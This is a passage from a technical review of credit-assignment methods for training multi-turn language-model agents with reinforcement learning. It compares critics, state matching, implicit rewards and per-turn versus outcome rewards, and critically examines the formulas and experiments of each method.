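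Fang and colleagues say they eliminate the problem of unmatched states, but their formula appears only to reduce it. The weighted average includes the rollout's own return, and a state always has a similarity of 1 with itself. In a group of eight, if the other seven states all have a similarity of 0.5, the rollout's own return gets 95% of the weight. The baseline is then almost equal to the return, so the advantage is close to 0. As written, the formula also compares states only at the same turn number, so it would not compare the searches in attempts 1 and 4 above.

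Similar wording also doesn't always mean a similar situation. Search pages for 12 May and 13 May might differ by a single character, even though only one leads to a correct booking.

ProxMO also increases the advantage of a rare success and reduces the penalty for a rare failure. At the recommended settings, this adjustment changes an advantage by at most 2.3%, whatever the success rate. When a quarter of the attempts succeed, for example, it multiplies a success's advantage by 1.008. Fang and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed the adjustment, but it is hard to see how such a small change could have had much effect.

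### Critics that value whole turns

A critic learns to predict the return from any state, including ones it has never encountered, so it doesn't need matching states. PPO uses these predictions token by token, as the last section showed. ArCHer (2024) instead trains the critic on complete replies. According to Zhang, ArCHer was the first method to treat long conversations as needing different credit assignment from single answers.

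ArCHer's critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after the agent sends reply *a* in state *s*. It learns from both stored and new conversations, by training its prediction at each turn to match the reward plus its prediction at the next turn. A second procedure uses this value as the reward for the reply and raises or lowers the probability of individual tokens accordingly. Zhang reports that in ArCHer's experiments, ordinary PPO with a single reward per episode failed to learn an effective policy, while the two-level method succeeded.

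SWEET-RL, developed at Meta, gives the critic the correct answer during training, while the agent has to work without it. The answer often makes it immediately clear whether a turn was useful. The critic's scores are used to rank alternative replies, and the agent learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones. In the airline example, the critic could use the simulated customer's secret instructions to detect a search for the wrong date, even if the list of flights looks reasonable.

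A critic with this extra information can reward luck. If the customer hasn't mentioned a date, an agent that happens to guess 12 May gets credit from a critic that has the answer. Over many customers this evens out, because the same guess is usually wrong. More generally, if a fact is settled before the turn begins, a baseline that depends on it cancels on average, for the same reason that past rewards do. However, Zhang's description of SWEET-RL also gives the critic access to the rest of the conversation, which depends on the agent's action. A baseline that already reflects a successful ending could be close to 1 both before and after the decisive turn, leaving that turn with no credit.

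Turn-PPO gives the critic the same input as the agent, but Li and colleagues have it make one prediction per turn instead of one per token, after the environment's message and before the agent replies. If λ = 0, a turn's advantage is the temporal-difference error from one prediction to the next, and every token in the reply gets this number. They argue that token-level prediction is harder because the critic's input grows by one token at a time within a reply but may grow by a whole web page between replies.

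Counting in turns also makes discounting practical. A discount of 0.99 per token would shrink a reward 1,000 tokens away to less than 0.01% of its value, while a discount of 0.99 per turn leaves about 90% after ten turns. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both γ and λ fixed at 1, whereas Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9.

Turn-PPO earned slightly higher average rewards than token-level PPO on WebShop (0.75 against 0.73 with Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.80 against 0.77 with Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning mode). The gap was larger on Sokoban, at 2.29 against 1.93 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.74 against 2.90 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

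These results don't isolate the effect of the critic, because Turn-PPO also clips whole turns. It multiplies the probability ratios of all tokens in a reply, so if each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the reply's ratio is 1.64, above the usual limit of 1.2. Li and colleagues observed much more clipping as a result, and attribute the smoother training to it.

### Turn and token credit together

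With Turn-PPO, every token of a failed search call gets the same blame, although only the date was wrong. Chen and colleagues' method, VETTA, estimates both kinds of credit with one critic. The critic has two outputs, one predicting the return before a reply and the other predicting it before each token. The method calculates a turn advantage and a set of token advantages, then combines them:

A_(k,j) = A_turn,k + α · (A_token,k,j − average of A_token over turn k)

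Subtracting the average lets the token part shift credit within the reply without changing the total. Suppose the search has a turn advantage of −0.4 and three tokens with advantages of 0, −0.1 and −0.8, the last for the wrong date. The token advantages average −0.3. With α = 1, the combined advantages are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9, which still average −0.4 but place most of the penalty on the date.

With Qwen2.5-7B, VETTA completed 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and Turn-PPO completed 94.3%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, they completed 52.2% and 50.7%. On picture Sokoban with a sparse reward, VETTA solved 84.9%, Turn-PPO 78.1% and token-level PPO 35.4%. Most of the improvement over token-level PPO on Sokoban and ScienceWorld came from valuing whole turns. The error bars come from running each trained model three times and don't include variation between training runs,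 so gaps of one or two points may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with different kinds of credit.

| Credit used to train the agent | Critic trained on both turns and tokens | Critic trained on that level only |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Token | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn plus token, not centred | 55.0% | – |
| Turn plus centred token | 72.8% | – |

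Centring raised the score from 55.0% to 72.8%. But the scores for turn credit and token credit also changed a great deal, in opposite directions, depending on what else the critic learned, so the fairest comparison for VETTA is probably the best single-level result, 68.0%, which it beat by 4.8 points. The value of α also differed by benchmark, from 0.25 on ScienceWorld to 3 on WebShop, so a new task may need its own tuning.

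In the experiments, a critic with only the first two layers of the pretrained model did better than one with all 28. It also cut the time spent on the critic from 152 to 20 seconds per step on ALFWorld, and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop. The usual objection to PPO, that the critic is as large as the agent, may therefore be weaker for tasks like these.

### Differences in predicted success

Another family of methods uses a prediction of success as the source of the reward itself. If a model predicts a 50% chance of success before a flight search and 70% after it, the search earns 0.2. RUDDER, a method from 2019 that predates training of this kind for language models, introduced this scheme by training a network to predict the total reward from a partial episode. SPA-RL applies it to language-model agents. As Zhang explains, a small network estimates progress *p* between 0 and 1 after each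 turn, and the turn's credit is

c_t = p_t − p_(t−1)

Training makes the network's last estimate match the outcome, so the credits, which are differences between successive estimates, add up to the outcome minus the initial estimate. The sum telescopes as it does in potential-based shaping. But here the differences replace the outcome reward instead of supplementing it, so errors in the network change which turns get credit, and the 1999 guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't cover this case.

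A trainer can also estimate the chance of success from a given point by having the agent continue from there several times and counting the successes. VinePPO does this for mathematical reasoning, where continuing only requires generating more text and there is no database or customer to return to an earlier state.

The estimates are also noisy. With eight continuations before the search and eight after it, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, larger than the 0.2 improvement in the example. AgentPRM avoids the reruns by training a critic on ordinary rollouts. Zhang reports that AgentPRM needed an eighth as many samples as a reward model trained on repeated continuations. However, a critic's predictions can have systematic errors that counting successes does not introduce.

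### Rewards from a model's own probabilities

In open-ended conversation, states rarely repeat and progress is hard to define. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use only a ranking of finished conversations. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model alongside the agent. It starts as a copy of the agent's base model and learns from pairs of rollouts for the same task, one better than the other. Training raises the probability of the better rollout's actions relative to those in the worse one, a technique called direct preference optimisation. The reward for action *a* in state *s* is

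r(s, a) = β · log( π_reward(a | s) / π_old(a | s) )

where π_reward is the second model, π_old is the agent that produced the rollout and β sets the scale. If the second model gives a search a probability of 0.30 and the agent gave it 0.20, the reward is +0.41β. If the second model gives it only 0.10, the reward is −0.69β.

The trainer standardises these rewards across all turns in a group of rollouts and adds them to the usual episode advantage. Nobody has to label individual turns, but the trainer must keep a second model in memory, much as PPO keeps a critic.

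Liu and colleagues prove that the training objective corresponds to a reward for each step, and that the sum of these rewards predicts which rollout is better. Their proof doesn't establish that each step gets the right share of the credit. Suppose every successful rollout contains both a friendly greeting and a search on the right date, and every failed one contains neither. The second model could credit either the greeting or the search and fit the rankings equally well. Separating their effects requires rollouts that contain one without the other, so the method works best when the agent tries varied combinations of actions.

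Liu and colleagues tested iStar on SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two language models with private goals hold a conversation, such as a negotiation. The agent's scores for achieving its goal rose by up to 14% when it talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also awarded the scores, so an agent that learned what GPT-4o responds well to could have benefited in both the conversation and the scoring.

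*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio but trains the second model to predict the outcome score instead of ranking pairs. The method, ITPO, calculates a log-ratio for each token and adds these up over the turn. In a tutoring example, the token values fluctuated throughout training, and even words such as "with" and "please" sometimes received high rewards. The turn totals stabilized sooner. From the 20th training step onwards, the first turn consistently ranked highest, which Wang and colleagues interpret as credit for clearing up an ambiguity early. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the credit is correct.

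A variant called Norm-ITPO turns the totals into shares of the outcome. If z_k is the total for turn *k* and R is the outcome score, the turn's reward is

R · exp(z_k / η) / Σ_j exp(z_j / η)

Suppose three turns have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the outcome score is 0.8 and η = 1. The rewards are then 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A small η gives nearly all of the outcome score to the turn with the highest total, and a large η divides it almost equally. Wang and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that exactly one turn was decisive and treating each turn's share of the score as the probability that it was the decisive one.

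That assumption causes problems. If a booking needs both the right customer and the right date, the two turns that establish them are both essential but must split a single reward. A later turn can also reduce the credit for an earlier one. Suppose two conversations have the same first turn and the same outcome score of 1. If the turn totals are 1, 0 and 0, the first turn earns 0.58, but if they are 1, 0 and 3, it earns only 0.11. GRPO compares first turns with each other, so training would encourage the opening in the first conversation and discourage the same opening in the second. And if the outcome score is 0, every turn gets 0, so the shares don't show which mistake ruined the conversation.

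The researchers tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with a language model playing the user in each. They report better results than rewarding the outcome alone, whether they trained with PPO, GRPO or a related method. They also compared ITPO with splitting the outcome reward between turns at random, which tests whether any division of the reward would have helped.

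### Asking a language model who deserves the credit

Sotopia-RL, a method for training agents in social conversations like those in SOTOPIA, uses a language model to assign credit. Wang and colleagues describe it as using a detailed rubric and a judge to reward individual turns. In the version they tested against ITPO, the judge reads the whole conversation and gives each turn a weight, which is multiplied by the outcome score to give the turn's reward. Unlike the turn judges described earlier, this judge can consider what happened next, such as when a question that looked pointless at turn two turns out to have revealed the customer's real problem at turn six.

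Wang and colleagues cite Sotopia-RL as evidence that giving the whole reward to the most important turn works well in social simulations. They object that its rubric has to be written for each task, that judges have biases, and that calling a judge during training is slow. They also report better results with ITPO than with their own version of the judge. However, they used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge to save time and money, and a stronger model might have done better.

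Some methods ask a model how the conversation might have gone if the agent had acted differently at a given turn. C3 replaces the turn with a default action, has a language model estimate how the conversation would have ended, and subtracts this estimate from the real outcome to get the turn's credit. HCAPO has a model read the completed rollout and then write alternative continuations for each turn. Both methods avoid rerunning the environment, but the model's predictions may be wrong. If it wrongly believes that an airline would have accepted a late cancellation, the agent is penalized for not requesting one. Zhang also warns that knowing the result doesn't let a judge tell a good decision from a lucky one.

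### What does the credit measure?

Zhang gives a precise definition of the credit that these methods are trying to estimate. Let *a* be the action the agent took and *a′* an alternative. The credit is

Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) ], starting from the same state

where R(a) is the final reward if the agent takes action *a* and then continues as usual, and E is the average over whatever chance events follow.

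Under this definition, a turn has credit only relative to an alternative. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after searching the right date, 10% after searching the wrong date, and 80% after first asking the customer to confirm the date. The right search then has a credit of +0.6 compared with the wrong search and −0.1 compared with asking. Comparing the search with the agent's average result instead gives the advantage that PPO and GRPO try to estimate. Credit also depends on how well the agent acts in the rest of the episode. For example, finding the right list of flights helps little if the agent always books the first one.

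Zhang's first proposition states that a trainer can estimate this credit, Δ, without bias if it restores the exact state before the turn, tries both actions from it, and lets the same agent finish the episode under the same rules. The estimate is the average difference in reward. In the airline example, the trainer must restore the database and the simulated customer, including any hidden memory or settings. Feeding the same transcript back to the agent isn't enough, because a seat that was free in the original run may since have been booked.

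In his second proposition, Zhang proves that without restored states or further assumptions, a trainer may be unable to determine even the sign of a turn's credit from transcripts alone. His proof describes two worlds that produce identical records. For example, half of an airline's customers might be members. The agent knows which ones are, but the transcripts don't record it. It offers every member a voucher and every non-member a refund, and every customer accepts. The two worlds differ only in how customers would have responded to the other offer.

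| Customers | What the transcripts show | Other offer, first world | Other offer, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Voucher accepted | Refund rejected | Refund accepted |
| Non-members | Refund accepted | Voucher accepted | Voucher rejected |

In the first world, a voucher works for every customer and a refund works for only half of them, so the credit for offering a voucher instead of a refund is +½. In the second world, the two success rates are swapped, so the credit is −½. The transcripts are the same in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which world they came from.

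The example depends on a link between the agent's choice and something missing from the record. Ordinary reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the trainer has the agent's full input. Given that input, the agent picks its action at random according to its own probabilities, so the choice can't be linked to the customer's hidden instructions. A trainer who sees both actions often enough from the same input can compare their results fairly. In a long conversation, though, the same input may never occur twice, so a critic has to generalise from other conversations.

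The danger returns when a method ignores part of the input. Suppose GiGPO matches states by the database's latest reply alone. Agents that looked up the wrong customer earlier tend to apologise, and their annoyed customers often give up. Among the matched states, apologising is correlated with failure, so it gets a negative advantage even if it kept some customers from leaving. The same error can occur when a company trains on old transcripts of human staff who could see notes missing from the transcripts.

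Zhang classifies critics, judges and probability ratios as proxies unless someone has checked them against restored states or justified the assumptions needed to learn from records. Training with a proxy can still produce a good agent, but a good final score doesn't show that the proxy credited each turn correctly.

Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment and counted 32 whose methods respond to a lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps. The count reflects the problem these methods address, not faulty checks in the papers themselves. The 42 papers were not a random sample of the field, and 15 of them concern reasoning within a single answer. The classification was also uncertain, since the two researchers who independently coded the papers disagreed on six of them for this question. Their agreement beyond chance was lower here than on the other five questions they coded (Cohen's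 kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhang recommends testing judges and critics against reruns from restored states. To distinguish a 70% chance of success from a 50% chance by two standard errors, a trainer needs about 46 reruns of each action, or 92 conversations for one turn. That is practical for a sample of turns, but not for every turn in training.

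## Do per-turn rewards train better agents than an outcome reward?

Per-turn rewards sometimes train better agents than an outcome reward. In direct comparisons, agents trained with per-turn rewards have scored from 14 points below to 50 points above agents trained on the outcome alone, though in the 50-point case the outcome-only training seems to have collapsed. Experimental design explains part of this spread. Adding turn rewards can give the agent information that a pass-or-fail score lacks, move credit from some turns to others, and change the size of the update. Few experiments separate these effects.

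### Search questions and box puzzles

Wei and colleagues compared their terminal, merged and per-turn reward structures. In their largest experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions by searching Wikipedia over at most four turns, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each intermediate turn. The judge, which had the correct answer, gave 0.1 for correct formatting or −0.2 for incorrect formatting. It added 0.3 if the search returned useful information and subtracted 0.1 for every search so far. A correctly formatted, useful search earned 0.3 if it was the first and 0.1 if it was the third. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over seven sets of questions.

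| Training method | Outcome only | Merged | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on whole episodes | 43.2% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| PPO with each turn as a separate example | 33.5% | 28.0% | 29.3% |

The 1.5-point gain in the first row is hard to attribute to better credit assignment. The outcome-only agent is a published checkpoint from Search-R1, another team's project, and the merged figure comes from a different paper. (Its seven scores average 41.9%, not the printed 42.9%.) The per-turn agent also earned rewards for formatting, unlike the outcome-only agent, and followed the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5%. Its largest gain, 4.2 points, came on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the outcome-only agent's formatting was worst (80.6%). On the three sets of simpler questions, it gained less than a point each. Some of the improvement may therefore come from writing answers that the scoring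 program can read.

The training curves are better evidence, because Wei and colleagues plot five runs for each reward structure. With per-turn rewards, accuracy rose faster over the first 100 steps and then kept improving. With the other two structures, accuracy varied a lot between runs and sometimes fell, especially on multi-hop questions, which require the agent to combine several facts. Tripling the turn reward's penalty for searching lowered accuracy, and removing the penalty made the number of searches erratic.

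Two other per-turn methods in the same comparison did worse than outcome-only PPO. *StepSearch* scored 37.3%, and PPR, which uses a trained reward model, scored 39.3%. *StepSearch* followed the required format only 55.5% of the time, so its low score may not be a fair measure of its turn rewards.

In the table's second row, the outcome reward did better than per-turn rewards. The agents trained with per-turn rewards often collected high rewards and still gave wrong answers. Wei and colleagues treated each turn as an independent example, which probably cut the link between a search and the answer it made possible.

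The gap was much larger in their two-turn experiment with GRPO. The agent trained with per-turn rewards got 50% of questions right, while the outcome-only agent got none right and made no successful searches, although the base model had scored 4.7% before training. The outcome-only run seems to have collapsed, so the per-turn agent's 17-point lead over the agent trained with merged rewards is more informative.

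Wei and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images to solve Sokoban puzzles in at most three turns. Trained with PPO, the model solved 38.3% of the puzzles with the outcome reward, 50.8% with merged rewards and 65.6% with per-turn rewards. The merged and per-turn versions used the same rewards and differed only in when the agent received them, so comparing them is a cleaner test of timing.

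However, the agent could not have learned from the per-turn rewards which early pushes were good. Each puzzle had only one box, so the agent got the bonus for pushing the box onto its target in the same turn as the 10 points for solving the puzzle. The only other per-turn rewards were 0.5 for correct formatting and −0.1 for each unfinished step. Giving rewards every turn may still have helped by making the formatting more reliable, or by keeping rewards from earlier turns out of the credit for later ones.

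*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for turn rewards on long questions. Its system, M-ASK, uses one Qwen2.5-7B model in five roles: planning, searching, summarising the results, updating a set of notes and answering. During training, the model answers the question after every search. The searching, summarising and updating roles share a reward equal to the change in the answer's F1 score.

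When Chen and colleagues replaced these rewards with the final F1 score for every role, average F1 fell from 58.6 to 54.7 on single-fact questions and from 43.7 to 28.5 on multi-hop questions. They argue that a shared final score is enough for short tasks but doesn't show which step helped in longer ones.

However, 28.5 is a low score for outcome-only training. Search-R1, a single agent trained from the same model on the outcome alone, scored 35.6 on the same multi-hop questions. MMOA-RAG, which trains several roles on a shared final score, scored 36.3. The ablation shows that M-ASK depends on its turn rewards, but a well-designed agent would lose less without them than M-ASK did. The full M-ASK system beat Search-R1 by 8.1 points, and some of that advantage may come from dividing the work into roles.

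The stability test has the same problem. Search-R1 collapsed in nine out of ten runs by step 1,000, and M-ASK collapsed in none. But M-ASK also writes much shorter outputs and filters its search results, and either difference could have prevented a collapse.

### Reward frequency and partial credit

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often the agent received a reward in TextWorld, a text adventure game. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 3,000 episodes with PPO and with RLOO, which has no critic and compares each rollout with the average of the others for the same task. Before training, the model completed 29% of the games.

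| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (task completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

PPO showed no measurable improvement at the middle reward frequency, although RLOO did as well there as with the most frequent rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward density has to suit the algorithm. They may be right, but they report only one score per setting, without error bars, so an unlucky PPO run could also explain the dip.

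They found a larger difference on SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, where they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Rewarding the model only for passing every test raised its score from 4.0% to 4.2%, while rewarding it in proportion to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. When a language model wrote the tests instead, the score was 7.2% with tests from a specialised 8-billion-parameter model and 9.3% with tests from GPT-4.1.

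Although Wang and Ammanabrolu call the proportional reward dense, they appear to give it only once, at the end of the rollout. It adds partial credit to the outcome without assigning that credit to particular turns, so the improvement isn't evidence for rewarding turns separately. They also measure performance on SWE-Gym by the share of tests passed, which is what the proportional reward is based on, so an agent that learned to pass more tests without completing more tasks would still score higher.

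An all-or-nothing reward can work well when the agent already succeeds fairly often, because fewer groups of rollouts then fail completely. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) first trained web-browsing agents to imitate expert demonstrations, which brought their success rate to about 20%. GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise then raised the rate to 33.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 44.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

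Modecrua and colleagues cite this work by Wei, Yao and colleagues as finding that sparse rewards outperform dense ones for web navigation. But its main comparison includes no agent trained on dense rewards, and the paper mentions rewards for intermediate steps only as a possible extension. The results are good evidence that an outcome reward can be enough after a warm-up, but they do not show how turn rewards would have compared.

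### Why plausible turn rewards made an airline agent worse

Modecrua and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on the airline tasks from τ-bench. They first set the turn rewards by common sense. A tool call that matched the reference solution earned 1, a partial match at least 0.5, a read-only lookup 0.3, and any other change to the database 0.1. Errors and duplicate calls received small penalties.

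Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 58% of the test tasks before training, 54% after training with these per-turn rewards, and 68% after training with sparse rewards.

To explain the loss, the researchers examined how MT-GRPO handled the reward for lookups. Nearly every rollout contains lookups, so this reward varies little within a group, and standardising it left an average advantage of only about +0.05. In a failed rollout, MT-GRPO then adds an outcome advantage of about −0.87, for a total of about −0.82. Training therefore makes the lookup less likely, although the designers meant to encourage it.

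That reversal may not do much harm in the long run. The same lookups were about equally common in successful rollouts, where the outcome advantage is positive, so the two effects should roughly cancel over many rollouts. The remaining noise can matter a great deal in groups of four.

Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets the rewards from data. The researchers collected 5,952 rollouts and measured how strongly each type of turn correlated with success. Types with a weak correlation get a reward of 0, and the others get a reward proportional to their correlation. The researchers then check that the resulting advantages have the intended sign and repeat the process, usually two or three times. They also reduce the weight of the outcome advantage to 0.3 so that it is less likely to override a turn's own reward.

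The reward for exact matches with the reference stayed at 1 because they appeared in 68.4% of successful rollouts and 1.3% of failed ones. The reward for lookups went from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for unneeded changes to the database went from 0.1 to −0.1. Lookups are still useful, since an agent can't change a booking it hasn't found, but their presence doesn't distinguish success from failure if the agent always makes them.

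With calibrated rewards, the model completed 69.5% of the tasks, 15.5 points more than with the original turn rewards but only 1.5 points more than with sparse rewards, a difference of three of the 200 test conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 63.8% before training, 57.3% with the original turn rewards, 64.6% with sparse rewards and 66.7% with calibrated ones. Calibration clearly repaired the damage from badly chosen turn rewards, but the evidence that it beats a sparse reward is much weaker.

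Even the original 14-point gap may have little to do with the rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the sparse run. They attribute another 25% to credit assigned to uninformative turns, and the remaining 5%, less than one point, to advantages with the wrong sign. These percentages are uncertain because none of the runs in their tables changes only the learning rate.

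Another of their results suggests that tuning matters at least as much as reward design. Plain GRPO with a sparse reward scored 54% after 480 steps, the same as the failed dense version, while MT-GRPO with a sparse reward scored 68% after 60 steps. If every turn reward is 0, MT-GRPO's formula reduces to plain GRPO, so the two runs should have used nearly the same method. Stopping earlier may have helped the MT-GRPO run, since the smaller model's sparse run got much worse after step 70. The sparse version may also not have been purely outcome-based, since the researchers say it mainly credited correct tool calls and skipped routine lookups, which a single outcome score cannot do.

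### Spreading one score over the turns

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the information in a reward from its distribution across turns. They used the retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent might exchange an item in a customer's order. For each of five random seeds, Qwen3-14B produced one batch of 48 rollouts. The researchers then trained every version of the agent on that batch for a single policy update, so no version had better data than another.

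One version used a pass-or-fail outcome reward. The others gave partial credit based on how many database fields the agent had set correctly. They calculated a single advantage for each rollout from this score and distributed it differently. The table shows what happens to an advantage of +1 in a shortened exchange.

| Distribution | Look up customer | Look up order | Look up product | Make exchange |
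|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| By progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Shuffled (one example) | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The progress-based version gives each turn a share of the advantage proportional to the progress it made in the database. The shuffled version assigns the same shares to random turns. If progress-based credit helps because it goes to the right turns, shuffling it should make the agent worse. Uniform spreading assigns more credit in total, but every run reached a limit on the gradient's size, which kept the updates about equally large.

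After the update, Zhou and colleagues tested the agents on 19 tasks, four times each, and measured the share of required database changes that each agent got right.

| Training | Required changes made correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Pass-or-fail outcome | 48.4% |
| Partial credit, uniform | 56.3% |
| Partial credit, by progress | 51.0% |
| Partial credit, shuffled (four seeds) | 51.3% |

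Uniform partial credit, which every turn received, beat the pass-or-fail version by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 14.9). Rounding the partial credit to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of that benefit, so the score did not have to be precise. But progress-based credit did worse than uniform credit in all five seeds, and shuffling it made no clear difference. On the benchmark's measure of complete success, uniform credit reached 40.3% and progress-based credit 34.0%, compared with 36.7% for the untrained model.

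These scores are noisy. When the researchers retested four of the trained agents, the scores changed by −4.2 to +15.9 points. They therefore compare only agents tested in the same batch, which removes the noise those agents share. With five seeds, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### How much of the task can the verifier check?

Zhou and colleagues explain the result with a ratio they call verifier information density:

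V_d = k / C

where C is the number of turns the task needs and k is the number of those turns for which the verifier, the program that checks the result, shows any progress. In the retail tasks, the database changes only when the agent makes the exchange. All the measured progress fell on one turn in 98% of rollouts, so k was 1. A successful exchange needed five to eight tool calls, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.12 to 0.20.

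The other calls are necessary because the exchange requires ID numbers that the agent has to look up. In every successful rollout, the exchange used values that earlier lookups had returned. Progress-based credit gave those lookups no reward. Zhou and colleagues argue that a checker based on database changes will miss them unless someone labels the correct lookups or a language model judges them.

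They conclude that concentrating credit causes the damage and that the choice of turn is secondary. The shuffled version supports this only for a single update. In any one rollout, both versions credit about one turn. Across a batch of 48, however, random placement credits every kind of turn, including lookups, and its average is the same as uniform credit at a lower strength, with added noise. Progress-based credit never rewards lookups directly, however long training continues. Two methods with similar scores after one update could therefore diverge over hundreds of updates.

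To find out when targeted credit would beat uniform credit, the researchers built a small simulated task with 12 turns. Some turns were necessary, and a correct choice at a necessary turn counted only if all earlier necessary choices were correct. They varied the share of necessary turns that the verifier exposed, keeping the total credit equal. As this share rose from 0 to 1 over five settings, targeted credit scored 0.43, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.11 below uniform credit, then 0.36 above it. The two methods broke even at a share of about 0.81. The break-even share stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of four to ten necessary turns, and was about 0.95 when each turn counted independently.

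This crossover can't yet be used as a threshold for language models. Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce it with Qwen3-8B by giving the training procedure labels for which lookups were correct, but concentrated credit still did no better than uniform credit. The simulation also gives no credit to necessary turns that the verifier can't check, except the last one. A method that passes later rewards back to those turns could do better at a much lower ratio.

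### Replications and a test of breadth

The verifier can detect more progress on the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn tasks. The benchmark's checker runs after every turn and shows progress at about two of the five or six necessary steps, a ratio of roughly 0.4. With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, crediting only those steps scored 3.6 points below uniform credit, and moving the credit to random turns scored 3.4 points below it.

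The researchers repeated the comparison with ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-calling model from the Llama 3.1 family. In the first eight seeds, the difference was 3.4 points, but the confidence interval included zero. They ran a further 20 seeds, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found a difference of 5.4 points with an interval that excluded zero. Across all 32 seeds, concentrated credit scored 4.8 points lower.

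The methods showed no clear difference in three other settings: the telecom tasks, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two small models rarely completed the retail tasks, and the partial credit in the telecom tasks was too coarse to distinguish the methods. Zhou and colleagues say their theory predicts these results, since no way of distributing credit can help without successes to learn from. That is reasonable, but the results would also fit many other explanations, so they add little support for the theory.

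The researchers also used the 20 ToolACE seeds to test how widely to spread the credit. In most versions, they kept the total absolute credit in each rollout the same and changed only how many turns shared it. The table shows task success relative to splitting that total equally over all turns.

| Turns that receive credit | Difference in task success |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 points |
| About three, where the checker shows progress | −1.7 points |
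| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 point |
| All turns, each with the full advantage | +3.3 points |

Success rose as the credit covered more of the tool calls, which fits the theory. But on this benchmark, much of the apparent benefit of spreading credit came from giving out more of it. The last row is the usual GRPO arrangement, which gives out more total credit than the other versions. It beat credit at the checker's steps by 5.0 points, of which 1.7 came from spreading the same total more widely and 3.3 from the larger total. Doubling the learning rate for the concentrated version roughly halved the gap, to 2.4 points.

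Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that credits each turn with all the progress from that point onwards. In the retail example, every lookup would share the credit for the exchange that follows. On the Berkeley tasks with Qwen3-8B, this version scored 34.0%, the highest of the eight they compared. That was 4.5 points higher than crediting only the checker's steps, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.7, and 2.5 points higher than splitting credit equally over all turns, though the second interval included zero.

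This result limits how far the main experiment's findings apply to other methods. Progress-based credit fails there because each turn receives only its own share. MT-GRPO and MT-PPO normally count later rewards towards earlier turns, so a useful lookup can get credit even if it earns no reward itself. Zhou and colleagues' losing version resembles MT-GRPO with the weight on future turns set to zero.

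All of their comparisons between language models also stop after one policy update. This keeps the comparisons fair, because after a second update each agent would be learning from its own rollouts. But an agent that has learned to make the final exchange correctly might produce more successes for later updates to learn from, or it might forget how to look up the order, and one update can't show which effect would be larger.

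### Why do the experiments disagree?

The table compares the main results. For Zhou and colleagues, the "outcome score only" figure comes from the version that spread partial credit uniformly, because it used the same score as the progress-based version.

| Experiment | What scores each turn | Outcome score only | Turn rewards | Later rewards reach earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Wikipedia, PPO | A judge with the correct answer | 43.2% | 44.7% | Yes |
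| Wei and colleagues, Sokoban, PPO | The game's rules and a format check | 38.3% | 65.6% | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, multi-hop questions | The change in the answer's F1 | 28.5 | 43.7 | Yes |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, TextWorld, PPO | The game | 41% | 29% or 58% | Yes |
| Modecrua and colleagues, airline tasks | Comparison with reference tool calls | 68.0% | 54.0%, or 69.5% after calibration | Yes |
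| Zhou and colleagues, retail tasks | Changes in the database | 56.3% | 51.0% | No |

The retail result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the turn rewards in that test gave a turn no credit for what it made possible later. ProCredit also measured progress by checking the state of the environment, but it credited earlier turns for later progress, and it did better than merged rewards.

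The turn rewards also differ in how much information they provide. In the search experiments, the trainer had the correct answer, so a judge or an F1 score could distinguish a useful search from a useless one. The original airline rewards gave 0.3 for any lookup, even one for the wrong customer, which adds almost no information beyond the outcome reward. A learned score can distinguish more cases but may become less accurate as the agent changes, as happened with RSPO on WebShop.

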